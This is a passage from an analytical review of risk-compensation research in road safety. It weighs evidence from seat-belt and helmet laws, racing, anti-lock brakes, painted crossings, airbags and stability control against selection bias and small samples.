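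### Why laws save fewer lives than engineers expect

The US government had estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Anyone who took the government's number as the saving to expect if driving did not change would calculate that 46% to 73% of it had been offset, and might attribute the shortfall to more careless driving.

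Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to the government basing its figure on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, while the target referred to belt use among everyone on the road. The two rates differ because careful people are more likely to obey a belt law. *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Science Serving Society, 1991), a companion chapter to Leonard Evans's work on user responses, makes the related point that belts have their full effect across a population only when everyone wears one.

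Suppose a law raises belt use from 30% to 50%, and a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45%. If all drivers were equally likely to crash, deaths would fall by 10%. But suppose instead that their crash rates differ as follows:

| Group | Share of drivers | Crash rate (average = 1) | Wears a belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already willing | 30% | 0.5 | Before and after the law |
| Obeys the law | 20% | 0.7 | Only after the law |
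| Refuses | 50% | 1.42 | Never |

The law now affects only the middle group, who were fairly unlikely to crash anyway, so deaths fall by 7%. A researcher who expected 10% would report an offset of about a third, even though nobody in the example drives differently.

Selection should matter less as belt use approaches 100%, because the riskier drivers are then buckling up too, so the last few percentage points might save more lives than the first few. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and found no sign of it.

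Selection does not rule out compensation. If belted drivers took more risks on empty roads, the law would benefit occupants less without harming pedestrians, and the figures would look much the same. Leonard Evans compared the fall in deaths after belt laws with the fall he expected from belt effectiveness and selection together. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he concludes that the feedback parameter, f, lies between −0.1 and 0.2, which means that drivers offset at most a tenth of the benefit and may add to it. *Mandatory belt use and driver risk taking* reports that roadside observers also found no riskier driving after a belt law.

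### Taking helmets away

Repealing a helmet law tests risk compensation in reverse. In 1976, Congress stopped the federal government from withholding highway funds from states without a motorcycle-helmet law, and about half the states repealed or weakened theirs over the next few years. If riders aim for a constant level of risk, those who stopped wearing helmets should have ridden more carefully, and deaths should hardly have changed.

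*Motorcyclist Fatalities and the Repeal of Mandatory Helmet Wearing Laws* (Chenier and Evans, 1987) estimates that motorcyclist deaths rose by about 25% after repeal. That is close to the increase expected if riders had not changed how they rode. Suppose a helmet cuts the risk of death by 30% and the share of riders wearing one falls from 100% to 40%. For every 100 deaths that would occur if nobody wore a helmet, there would be 70 under the law and 88 after its repeal, a rise of 26%. Riders may have taken slightly more care, but not enough to make up for the missing helmets. The main doubt is whether repeal also attracted more people to motorcycling, which would increase deaths without making any individual rider less safe.

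A study from Nigeria, described by Leonard Evans, seems to show that a helmet law made riding far more dangerous. Motorcyclist deaths in one state rose from 5 in the two years before the law to 18 in the two years after it. The number of registered motorcycles grew by a third, so deaths per motorcycle rose by 171%. Evans doubts the result because it conflicts with American studies based on far more data. The numbers are also tiny, and if officials were getting better at recording accidents, recorded casualties would have risen anyway.

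### An imposed change that felt dangerous

Drivers sometimes respond strongly to a change they did not choose. For example, road casualties in Sweden fell temporarily after the country began driving on the right in 1967. Road-safety specialists had expected more accidents at first because everyone would have to unlearn old habits. Deaths also fell when Iceland made the same switch the following year.

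In Evans's formula, the switch had a negative engineering effect and a positive realised effect. If deaths should have risen by 10% but fell by 10%, then 10 = (1 + f) × (−10), so f = −2. The added danger was more than offset, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from drivers' own caution, because the Swedish government also ran a huge publicity campaign and temporarily lowered speed limits.

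The Swedish switch and the British belt law were both compulsory, and drivers could not help noticing either. But the switch made driving feel dangerous all the time, because Swedes met traffic on an unfamiliar side at every junction. British drivers felt a strap across the chest, though the road looked the same as before. This fits the earlier argument that feedback about danger matters more than noticing the equipment.

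### When extra risk wins races

Racing offers a harder test because drivers have a strong reason to use up any added protection by driving faster, since a second saved in one bend can decide who wins the prize money. The organisers impose the equipment, but drivers know exactly what it does. Researchers can also observe the same drivers before and after a rule changes, which reduces selection bias.

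Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. In 2001, after several drivers had died, NASCAR began requiring drivers to wear a restraint that stops the head from whipping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' is Racin'*, found that serious injuries then almost disappeared, but the number of accidents rose. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, reports a similar response in Formula One between 1963 and 1973, when crashes still killed drivers regularly.

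The head restraint is especially informative because it only reduces injury, so under Lund and O'Neill's argument about feedback, drivers should not respond to it. If Pope and Tollison are right, knowing about the protection and having a good reason to exploit it can be enough to make drivers take more risks. But other changes, such as the energy-absorbing walls that tracks began to install soon afterwards, may explain part of the fall in injuries and part of the rise in accidents.

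Even these drivers kept most of their protection, partly because the benefit of a very effective device is hard to cancel. If a device prevents 90% of the injuries that crashes would cause, crashes must become ten times as frequent to cancel the benefit. For a seat belt that prevents 45% of deaths, they need to rise by only 82%. Racing drivers also have reasons to avoid crashing however well protected they are, since a wrecked car cannot win. Accidents can therefore increase while injuries to protected drivers fall sharply, but people the device does not protect, such as mechanics in the pits, then face more danger.

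Racing drivers responded to safety equipment even when it was compulsory, so compulsion is unlikely to explain why ordinary drivers respond so little to seat belts. Motive is a better explanation, and it fits Hedlund's conditions for compensation. Most people on public roads gain little from driving closer to the limit, and traffic, speed limits and repair bills restrain them whether or not they wear a belt. However, racing drivers are unusual people, and their tolerance of danger may matter as much as the prize money. Studying road users whose pay depends on speed, such as couriers, could help separate the two explanations. If motive explains the difference, couriers should have responded to belt laws more than commuters did, but couriers are such a small share of drivers that state-wide death rates would barely show it.

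## Experiments and roadside measurements of behaviour

Death rates show little about how individual drivers respond to new equipment, so some researchers have watched drivers directly. They change a car, a road or a seat belt and record speed, following distance or when a driver pulls out. A reaction can show up within minutes, long before it causes a crash. Researchers can also compare how drivers respond to changes they feel constantly, such as extra power, and to protection they would feel only in a collision.

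### More power, more grip and a better view

A change in acceleration is among the most noticeable changes to a car. When drivers in Evans and Herman's experiment crossed in front of an oncoming car, they used up 0.37 of the 0.50 seconds of margin that better acceleration gave them. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, each driver alternated between full and restricted acceleration, with several practice starts before each series, so the result cannot be due to comparing cautious drivers with reckless ones.

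However, Jackson (1991) points out in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* that there were only seven drivers, all men. Jackson also argues that the remaining 0.13 seconds does not rule out a complete offset, because the drivers may have changed something nobody measured, such as their alertness. That defence makes Wilde's theory even harder to test.

Studded tyres grip better on ice but make little difference on dry roads. Rumar and colleagues secretly measured how fast Swedish drivers took bends. On dry roads, cars with and without studs went equally fast. On ice, cars with studs went 2.5 km/h faster on average but still had a larger margin before skidding. The drivers had chosen their own tyres, but the equal speeds on dry roads suggest that the difference on ice did not arise simply because faster drivers preferred studs.

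The size of the remaining margin is less certain, because Rumar and colleagues estimated the extra grip rather than measured it. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend is √(μgr), where μ is the grip between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius of the bend. If the radius is 100 metres and μ is 0.10 without studs, the limit is about 36 km/h. If studs raise μ by half, the limit rises by 8 km/h, and a driver who goes 2.5 km/h faster uses up less than a third of the gain. If studs raise μ by only 15%, the limit rises by 2.6 km/h, and the same driver uses up nearly all of the gain.

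Jackson makes this criticism and adds that when Rumar and colleagues expressed risk as a share of the maximum possible speed, the studded cars had a significantly larger margin in only one of the two types of bend. He also argues that a driver trying to keep total risk constant would leave a larger margin at higher speeds, because a crash would do more damage. The study is good evidence that drivers respond to grip but weak evidence about how much of the benefit they keep.

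An experiment by Wilson and Anderson, which Jackson describes, suggests that drivers compensate for better tyres only when they can feel the difference. People drove the same car with older cross-ply tyres and with radial tyres, which grip better. On 16 miles of public road, their speeds did not differ significantly, because normal driving did not demand enough grip to reveal which tyres were better. On a test track, where they had to change lanes abruptly, they drove about 6 km/h faster on radials and rated the risk as the same.

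Street lighting changes what drivers see throughout a night-time trip. In a Norwegian study that Vrolix summarises, Assum and colleagues recorded 273,780 vehicle speeds over three weeks before and four weeks after a road got lights, using daytime traffic and a neighbouring unlit stretch as controls. Drivers went faster on both straights and bends once the road was lit, and they reported being slightly less alert. They also made larger steering corrections when they drifted in their lane, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced concentration.

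Even so, a review that Vrolix cites found that lighting a dark road reduces injury accidents at night by 28% and fatal ones by 64% on average. These figures already include the effect of any faster driving, since the studies counted accidents after drivers had seen the lights. If, for example, lighting would have prevented 35% of injury accidents with no change in behaviour, then changes in behaviour cancelled 20% of that reduction. Nobody knows the true figure for lighting without a change in behaviour, so the Norwegian speeds show that some offset exists but not how large it is.

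Ward and Wilde reported a larger offset at a railway crossing without barriers or signals. They measured approach speeds before and after drivers got a clearer view of the track. Drivers approached faster after the change, while speeds at an unaltered crossing stayed much the same. Residents said the crossing felt safer, but Ward and Wilde found no demonstrable gain in safety. This fits Wilde's theory, though the study covers only one altered crossing.

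### Anti-lock brakes in taxis and on Ohio highways

Taxi drivers brake often, so they have more chances than most people to feel anti-lock brakes working. Like couriers, they can also earn more by finishing trips sooner.

In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which prevented selection bias. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

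The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, held their lane less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. Very hard braking was also more common. The paper identifies six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

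Equal accident totals would imply a complete offset if the accidents were equally serious. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* puts the offset below 100%, because the brakes seem to have prevented some serious crashes while changed driving caused milder ones. But Aschenbrenner and Biehl later examined another year of the company's accidents and found no difference in severity either. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did, however, have more accidents on slippery roads.

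This dispute is hard to settle because the number of crashes is small. A German forecast had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cut of that size, a study needs about 600 to 1,400 severe crashes in each group, which is probably more than one taxi company has. NHTSA later estimated that the brakes reduced cars' overall crash involvement by 6%, which would take about 4,000 crashes per group to detect. The Munich study is therefore much stronger evidence that the drivers changed their behaviour than that this change cancelled the brakes' benefit.

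For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 km/h, that difference is 15 metres. Another test found that anti-lock brakes could shorten stops from that speed by up to 30 metres, with the clearest benefit on wet roads. A driver who follows 15 metres closer may therefore still be safer in the rain but less safe on a dry road, where the brakes help less.

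Ordinary motorists reacted less, if at all. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was never significant on either wet or dry roads. People in newer cars drove significantly faster, which suggests that a car's general feel may matter more than anti-lock brakes.

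Mazzae and colleagues conclude that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in the real world. This goes further than their data, because they measured only speed on divided highways. Those measurements would not detect drivers who adapted by following more closely or braking later for junctions.

A good explanation for the weak response is that many drivers hardly know their cars have anti-lock brakes. In the telephone survey mentioned earlier, 18% could not say whether their car had them. In a related experiment, researchers suddenly pushed a foam car into drivers' paths. On dry pavement, 69% of the drivers did not press the pedal hard enough to activate anti-lock brakes or to lock ordinary ones, so most people could apparently go through an emergency without feeling the system work.

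Smiley and Rochford, whom Mazzae and colleagues cite, divided 80 people into four groups of 20 on a closed course. Two groups drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits, but only one of them practised hard stops. The group that practised drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while the group that did not practise was not significantly faster. Information alone therefore had little effect on speed. However, both anti-lock groups pressed the brake pedal harder, and Smiley and Rochford attributed the changes in behaviour more to knowledge than to practice.

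The taxi drivers may have responded because they had more to gain or because they had more chances to learn what the brakes could do. Comparing them with ordinary motorists cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would be to give commuters the same practice in hard stops, then record how closely they follow other cars on the way to work.

### Painted crossings

In the San Diego comparison, painted crossings had about twice as many casualties per pedestrian as unpainted ones. This case differs from better brakes because paint is easy to see and has no effect unless people change their behaviour. Its expected benefit depends on drivers giving way, so it is misleading to treat it as having a fixed engineering effect.

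Herms, who ran the study, compared one painted and one unpainted crossing at each of 400 junctions, which removed many differences in traffic and neighbourhood. But Jackson notes that Herms estimated how many people used each type of crossing from a separate set of junctions. Drivers hit 5.7 times as many people on the painted crossings, so the twofold difference in risk depends on the estimate that nearly three times as many people used them. If nearly six times as many people used them at the 400 junctions, the paint made no difference to the risk.

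Marked and unmarked crossings may also have attracted different pedestrians, since children and older people might prefer a marked one. Officials may have painted the side of the junction that was already harder to cross. Casualty counts also cannot show whether pedestrians looked before stepping out.

Zegeer and colleagues later compared 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked crossings in 30 American cities. Vrolix reports that they found no significant difference on two-lane roads, but that marked crossings were more dangerous on busier roads with several lanes. The difference was greatest for crashes in which one driver stopped and a second driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian.

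Pedestrians may stop looking once the first car has stopped. But the stopped car also blocks the view between the pedestrian and the second driver, so a crossing could become more dangerous just because more drivers give way. Risk compensation would then explain at most some of the extra casualties.

The effect of Israel's flashing green traffic lights, which warn drivers that the light is about to change, is similarly hard to interpret. Crashes rose after engineers introduced the lights. Some drivers sped up to get through, and others decided to go and then changed their minds, which led to more rear-end collisions. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* counts the lights as a safety measure that made things worse. Jackson points out that side-on collisions, which are more dangerous, became less common, so total harm, weighted by severity, did not change. Drivers seem to have used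 the warning both to stop safely and to save time.

### Protection that matters only in an accident

In *Driving safety and safety engineering*, Streff tested whether drivers respond to wearing a seat belt, even though a belt does not improve a car's grip or braking. Fifty-six students drove a go-kart on an oval clay track. Each drove two sets of 15 laps, and Streff randomly assigned who would wear a belt in each set. He told them to drive quickly but comfortably and said it was not a race.

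| Belt in first set | Belt in second set | Change in how safe drivers felt | Change in lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None detectable | Fell least |
| No | Yes | Rose, but only marginally significant | Fell most |
| Yes | No | Fell | Fell 7% |
| No | No | None detectable | Fell 7% |

Everyone got faster with practice. Students who put on a belt for the second set improved significantly more than those who wore one throughout, as risk compensation predicts. Streff writes in his summary that they also sped up more than the other groups, but his detailed tests show no significant difference from students who never wore a belt. The students who added a belt had also been the slowest group in the first set, which left them more room to improve, and they were still the slowest in the second. A comparison of lap times in the second set alone showed no effect.

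Students who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down. Streff suggests that 15 laps without an accident had convinced them they did not need to, or that they did not believe a university would put them in real danger. Either way, the results do not show drivers returning to a stable level of risk whenever their protection changes.

The belt may also have improved performance, as better tyres would, by making the kart easier to control. The track was so bumpy that the belt stayed locked for much of the time and held the students in their seats, and belted students reported greater comfort in the first set. A modern car belt gives no such help on a normal road because it moves freely until the car slows sharply.

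Streff doubted that the effect was strong enough to matter in traffic. Two thirds of the students said they drove the kart fast because it was exciting or fun, while most motorists mainly want to reach their destination. He also timed the students' drives on public roads from the university to the track and found almost no correlation with their kart speeds.

Streff attributes the pattern to the contrast between wearing a belt and not wearing one, which his students experienced within minutes. He proposed spreading the sets over two days to see whether the effect faded. A later Dutch experiment by Janssen offers some evidence that the effect can last. Janssen studied habitual belt wearers and non-wearers on a 105 km motorway route. The habitual non-wearers drove faster when he had them buckle up, and Vrolix reports that new wearers in a follow-up continued to drive faster and follow other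 vehicles more closely.

Geller, who supervised Streff's work, adds in ISHN that the Dutch drivers also changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later for an obstacle. The Dutch study is the best experimental evidence that people can respond to an injury-reducing measure they did not want. It applies mainly to committed non-wearers, who may enjoy risk more than other drivers. They also knew that a researcher was studying them, and some may have driven faster to show their dislike of the belt. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites another test-track experiment, which found no consistent change in speed when people put belts on or took them off.

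Roadside studies of seat-belt laws avoid the artificial setting of experiments. When Ontario made belts compulsory, Evans, Wasielewski and von Buseck measured the gaps that 4,812 drivers left behind the car ahead, with neighbouring Michigan as a control. Before the law, belted drivers left longer gaps than unbelted ones. Once the law brought former non-wearers into the belted group, its average gap should have shrunk even if nobody drove differently. The researchers expected a 17.8% reduction from this change alone and found 16%, so the new wearers showed no sign of following more closely. Jackson objects that only 50 to 60% of drivers wore belts after the law, so the most careful non-wearers may have been the first to obey.

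Compliance was much higher in Britain. *Mandatory belt use and driver risk taking* reports speeds and following distances measured around Birmingham five months before the 1983 law and seven to eight months after it. Drivers went faster on straight two-lane roads but slower on curved ones, and following distances did not change significantly. The study had no comparison area without a law, so it could not rule out other causes for either change. Still, drivers should not have slowed down on curves if they had become more reckless in general.

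These findings are compatible with Janssen's. Even if a belt law led stubborn non-wearers to drive faster, average speeds would rise only slightly, and the increase in deaths outside cars would be too small for most of the belt-law studies to detect.

Gamble and Walker's participants took more risks in a gambling task when wearing a bicycle helmet than when wearing a baseball cap. A helmet does not help anyone steer, so better control cannot explain this result, as it might explain the faster laps in the go-kart. But no one was riding a bicycle, and people who gamble more in a laboratory will not necessarily ride faster downhill. Testing that would require the same cyclists to ride the same route with and without a helmet, ideally over enough trips for the novelty to wear off.

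The benefits of taking risks are easier to see on a roof. *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment in which people fixed shingles to a real sloping roof while a virtual scene made it look 20 feet high. They worked under three levels of protection. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who falls, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer in exposed positions. Risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

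That is the largest increase the researchers observed, and it measures exposure, not injuries. If the equipment prevents 90% of the injuries that falls would cause, and falls rise by 55%, injuries still drop by 84.5%, so the extra falls cancel only about 6% of the benefit. Some of the extra exposure may be sensible, since one reason to put up a guardrail is to let people work near the edge. The participants presumably knew they could not fall 20 feet, which may have made them bolder at every level of protection.

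### Simulated accidents and real fines

Driving simulators let researchers count accidents without hurting anyone. Jackson had 24 people drive for four ten-minute sessions. He varied the speed limit and set the fine for an accident at either 50 cents or two dollars. He also fined people for speeding. Wilde's theory predicts fewer accidents when accidents cost more, but no lasting benefit from a lower speed limit, because drivers would take risks in other ways.

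The results matched both predictions. However, the first result fits Peltzman's model just as well, as do the bonus schemes that Wilde collected. The second is more distinctive, but the study had only 24 people and found no difference between them under the two limits. It would take many more drivers to show that the two limits produced the same number of accidents.

Hoyes and colleagues assumed in their overtaking experiment that faster cars ahead raised the danger, partly because two pilot participants agreed when interviewed. They also criticised earlier simulations for using points instead of anything like physical danger. Their own simulator looked more like driving, but a collision in it still hurt nobody, and losing two dollars in Jackson's simulator is a poor substitute for the risk of injury.

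### Whether people knew about the protection

Few of these experiments show how people respond to protection they do not notice, because the experimenters seldom hid it. Evans and Herman let drivers practise with each level of acceleration. The students in Streff's experiment buckled or unbuckled a belt, and the roofers could see the guardrails. Smiley and Rochford explained the benefits of anti-lock brakes to everyone who drove with them, so no group had the brakes without knowing it.

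Researchers had good reason to make the protection obvious, because they wanted to find out whether compensation happens at all. The gap-acceptance and tyre studies show that it happens, sometimes within minutes, when people can feel that they have more room for error. But these results probably overstate the response to equipment that people forget about or never discover.

The Ohio highway study came closer to testing unnoticed protection, since nobody drew the drivers' attention to their brakes. But the researchers did not ask the filmed drivers what they knew about the brakes, so they could not separate people who had practised hard stops from people who had never heard of the system. The informed drivers could therefore have responded to the brakes even though average speed did not differ significantly.

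A fleet like Munich's could provide a better test. Researchers could switch off the anti-lock system in half the cars and tell half the drivers in each group that it was working. If only the drivers who believed they had the system drove faster, belief would be enough to cause compensation. If drivers with working anti-lock brakes gradually sped up without being told they had them, they would be responding to the feel of the car. Deceiving people about their brakes would be unsafe on public roads, so the experiment would need a closed course, where it could not run for the months or years that a gradual response might take.

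Short experiments also leave it uncertain how many injuries a change in behaviour causes. A driver who follows 0.6 seconds closer has given up some safety margin, but the number of injuries depends on how often the car ahead stops suddenly and how well the brakes work when it does. Serious crashes are so rare that only the records of whole national fleets contain enough of them to measure the loss of safety, and even several years of taxi records are too small a sample.

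## Crash and insurance records of cars with airbags, anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

National crash and insurance records cover far more accidents than any experiment, so they can help show whether a change in driving leads to more deaths. But police files include only people who crashed. Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that researchers who rely on these files cannot tell how many crashes a device prevented or how many more careless driving caused.

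### What police files leave out

Their argument comes down to a simple product:

injuries per driver = crashes per driver × injuries per crash

Police files alone can show only the chance of injury once a crash has happened. Suppose 10,000 drivers have 100 crashes a year, and 10 of these cause an injury. The drivers then get airbags, which cut the chance of injury in a crash by 20%, but they become less careful and have 125 crashes. There are still 10 crashes with injuries, so the extra crashes have cancelled the airbags' benefit. A researcher who has only the crash reports sees the share with injuries fall from 10% to 8%, and reports a 20% benefit.

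Devices that prevent crashes can cause the opposite error. If 10 of every 100 crashes cause injuries, and better brakes prevent one of those 10 and 30 of the others, 69 crashes remain, nine of them with injuries. The share with injuries rises from 10% to 13%, which makes the brakes look harmful.

Maheshri and Winston also reject three methods of accounting for the missing drivers. Comparing a belted and an unbelted occupant of the same car, as Leonard Evans did in 1986, controls for the severity of the crash but not for how often belted drivers crash. Other researchers treat the drivers not at fault in two-car collisions as a random sample of traffic, but skilled drivers are seldom in that group because they often avoid other people's mistakes. Cameras inside cars record only volunteers, who know they are being recorded.

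This is a strong objection to treating injuries per crash as the realised effect, but a weaker reason to discard the data, because measuring an offset also requires an estimate of the engineering effect. For an airbag, the change in injuries per crash is a reasonable estimate of the engineering effect, provided the crashes are equally violent. The objection does not apply to studies that divide crashes by the number of registered or insured cars, since that number includes cars that never crashed.

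Maheshri and Winston's main illustration exaggerates the problem because it compares two different effects. The crash-based estimates that seat belts cut deaths by roughly 40 to 60% describe a person who puts on a belt. The studies of state laws, which found reductions of less than 10%, describe a whole state in which a law persuaded some people to do so. Maheshri and Winston blame the gap on methods that ignore behaviour, but in the earlier belt-law example deaths fell by at most 10% because the law persuaded only some people to wear belts, although nobody drove differently.

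### Airbags and the people who drove with them

In the early 1990s, only some American cars had airbags, and the law did not require them in all new cars until the 1998 model year. Researchers could therefore study protection that many drivers had chosen, or had at least accepted along with a car they wanted. Lund and O'Neill's argument about feedback predicts that drivers would not change their behavior in response to airbags.

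Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are drivers of air-bag-equipped cars more aggressive?*, concluded that drivers responded to airbags. They found that injury claims for a car model rose, relative to other models, after it gained an airbag. Vrolix reports that the increase appeared in only two of the four year-to-year comparisons. In an earlier study of 21 models, Hoffer and Millner found that relative injury claims rose for 16 and claims for damage to the car rose for 18.

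Peterson and colleagues also examined fatal accidents in Virginia in 1993. According to Reason's *Nanny State* (1996), cars with airbags made up 44% of recent models but 48% of the single-car accidents that killed only the driver. If airbags cut such deaths by 24%, these cars should have accounted for about 37% of the accidents. The magazine gives 33%, apparently without allowing for the fall in total deaths. A 48% share would require cars with airbags to have about 55% more potentially fatal crashes per car than the others.

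In one state in one year, drivers with airbags were at fault in nearly three quarters of fatal collisions between a car with an airbag and a car without one. Because each collision involved one car of each kind, equally careful drivers should have been at fault about equally often, however many cars on the road had airbags. Taken at face value, the figure means that drivers with airbags were almost three times as likely to cause such a collision. That would be a very large response to a device most drivers never see working. It seems more likely that the two groups of drivers already differed, or that there were too few collisions to give a reliable figure.

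Peterson and colleagues considered whether claims rose because bad drivers had been keener to buy airbags. They reasoned that the worst drivers would then have bought the first models, so the rise in claims should have faded as airbags spread, but it did not. This rules out only a difference between buyers that fades over time, and claims could also have stayed high if bad drivers made up a growing share of the people driving new cars.

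*Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag‐Equipped Vehicles* (Harless and Hoffer, 2003) found that people driving rental cars were much more likely than other drivers to do something seriously dangerous. The share of new cars in daily rental service more than doubled while airbags were spreading. If renters cause twice as many injury claims per driver as owners, and their share of a model's drivers rises from 10% to 25%, average claims rise by 14% without anyone reacting to an airbag. Renters may be careless because somebody else owns the car, but that is moral hazard rather than risk compensation.

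National totals do not settle the matter either. In a chapter on airbags from Science Serving Society, Leonard Evans notes that deaths among drivers and front passengers stayed roughly level from 1994 to 2002, while the share of drivers with airbags rose from 13% to 60%. Evans considers this enough to reject the official forecast that airbags would prevent 12,100 deaths, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. If an airbag lowered a driver's risk of death by 10%, the increase in airbag coverage would have cut driver deaths by only about 5%, and growth in traffic could easily have hidden that.

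### Separating the driver from the device

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to deal with selection by modelling both who acquires a device and who crashes. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and linked the answers to accident records for 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

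In simplified form, the model has three equations, which Winston and colleagues estimated together:

1. Chance of an accident = γ × airbag + λ × anti-lock brakes + effect of the driver's circumstances + u₁
2. Chance of having an airbag = effect of the driver's circumstances, insurance discounts and past cars + u₂
3. Chance of having anti-lock brakes = effect of the same kinds of influences + u₃

The u terms stand for everything the survey did not measure, such as caution. Cautious people may be more likely to have an airbag and less likely to crash, so the model allows the u terms to be correlated. γ and λ then measure the net effect of each device, including any change in driving.

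Winston and colleagues found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had offset the benefit by making faster trips, although they had no data on driving speeds. They also found that the buyers seemed to be mostly safety-conscious, and thought such people could offset the benefit without driving in an extreme way.

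The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so even a large effect might not be statistically significant. Winston and colleagues' best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about 69% to a rise of about 29%. They cite NHTSA forecasts that early airbags would cut injuries by 20% and more serious outcomes by up to 40%. The best estimate implies that half the benefit was offset if the engineering effect was 40%, and none of it if the effect was 20%. Winston and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot rule out a partial offset, so their study is poor evidence for a complete one.

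To remove selection, the model relies mainly on insurance discounts and past cars, which must affect which devices a driver has without being connected to how safely that person drives. Past cars are a doubtful choice, because someone cautious enough to pick an airbag last time is probably still cautious. That would make airbags look more protective than they are, so the true offset could be larger than the estimate suggests. Maheshri and Winston now argue that data on individual drivers rarely contain a variable that meets this condition. Their objection applies to the 2006 study too, though that study included drivers who never crashed.

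Another way to remove selection bias is to compare the same drivers before and after they change cars. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, tracked insurance claims for injuries to other people among 17,002 Taiwanese owners who switched cars. An airbag protects only the people inside the car, so if these claims rose or fell after an owner's airbags changed, that would suggest the owner was driving differently.

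Owners who moved to a car with better airbags had no significant increase in claims, but those who moved to worse airbags were less likely to have a new claim, as risk compensation predicts. This is the reverse of the go-kart result, where students who lost their belts did not slow down. But a few crashes more or fewer could change the finding for worse airbags. Only about 1% of Taiwanese drivers had such a claim in a given year, so one would expect about nine claims among the roughly 940 owners who moved to worse airbags.

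Hoy and colleagues also found that owners who moved to a better braking package more often went from having a claim to having none. They infer that the better brakes still provided at least part of their benefit. But some owners may have wrecked a car in the first year, replaced it with a newer one that had better brakes, and avoided a second crash only because crashes are rare.

### Anti-lock brakes and the direction of the harm

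Anti-lock brakes produced a stranger pattern, in which some types of crash became less common and others more common. Vrolix summarises several studies, including work by Kahane, by Hertz and colleagues, and by Evans and Gerrish:

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead on a wet road | −32% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | +30% | Evans and Gerrish |
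| Hitting a moving car ahead on a dry road | +23% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Fatal single-vehicle crash on a dry road | +29% | Kahane |
| Fatal rollover | +60% | Hertz and colleagues |

Cars with anti-lock brakes are probably hit from behind more often because they stop sooner than the cars following them, which would happen even if their drivers behaved as before. This effect should shrink as more of the cars behind also get the brakes. The 23% rise on dry roads is better evidence of changed driving, since the brakes help least there. It is also consistent with ordinary motorists following more closely, as taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo did.

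The single-vehicle crashes are harder to explain. Farmer and colleagues compared General Motors models before and after anti-lock brakes became standard on them. Most buyers had not picked the brakes as an extra, so differences between drivers who choose them and drivers who don't should have had little effect. The cars with anti-lock brakes killed fewer pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, but the risk of a crash that killed someone inside the car rose by 24%.

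Peltzman's theory predicts the opposite for devices that protect only occupants. The theory fits brakes less well, but recklessness alone would not normally spare pedestrians. According to Farmer and colleagues, people outside the car benefited because the driver could steer around an obstacle while braking hard. That ability could also send a car off the road if a frightened driver turns the wheel too far. If so, part of the added danger comes from how drivers handle an emergency rather than how much risk they accept beforehand.

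An Australian study by Delaney and Newstead found a similar mixture. Cars with anti-lock brakes ran off the road about 36% more often but had fewer of several kinds of collision, and their overall risk was unchanged. This does not show that riskier driving cancelled the brakes' benefit if the brakes themselves, or how drivers used them in an emergency, caused some of the extra crashes. In a later analysis that included owners who had chosen the brakes as an option, Hertz found that rollovers were the only significant harm that remained.

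### Systems that wait for an emergency

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Drivers seldom feel it working, so it is closer than anti-lock brakes to being a measure that prevents crashes without being noticed. Using American crash data from 1997 to 2004, NHTSA estimated that stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% for cars and 70% for light trucks and vans.

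af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023), in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, expect the benefit across a whole population to be smaller than such estimates suggest. They object that earlier studies did not control for who bought the system or for drivers adapting to it, and that the largest figures apply only to narrow types of crash. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), they add a doubt about induced exposure, the most common method in this research. It uses crashes that the system should not affect to estimate how much people drive.

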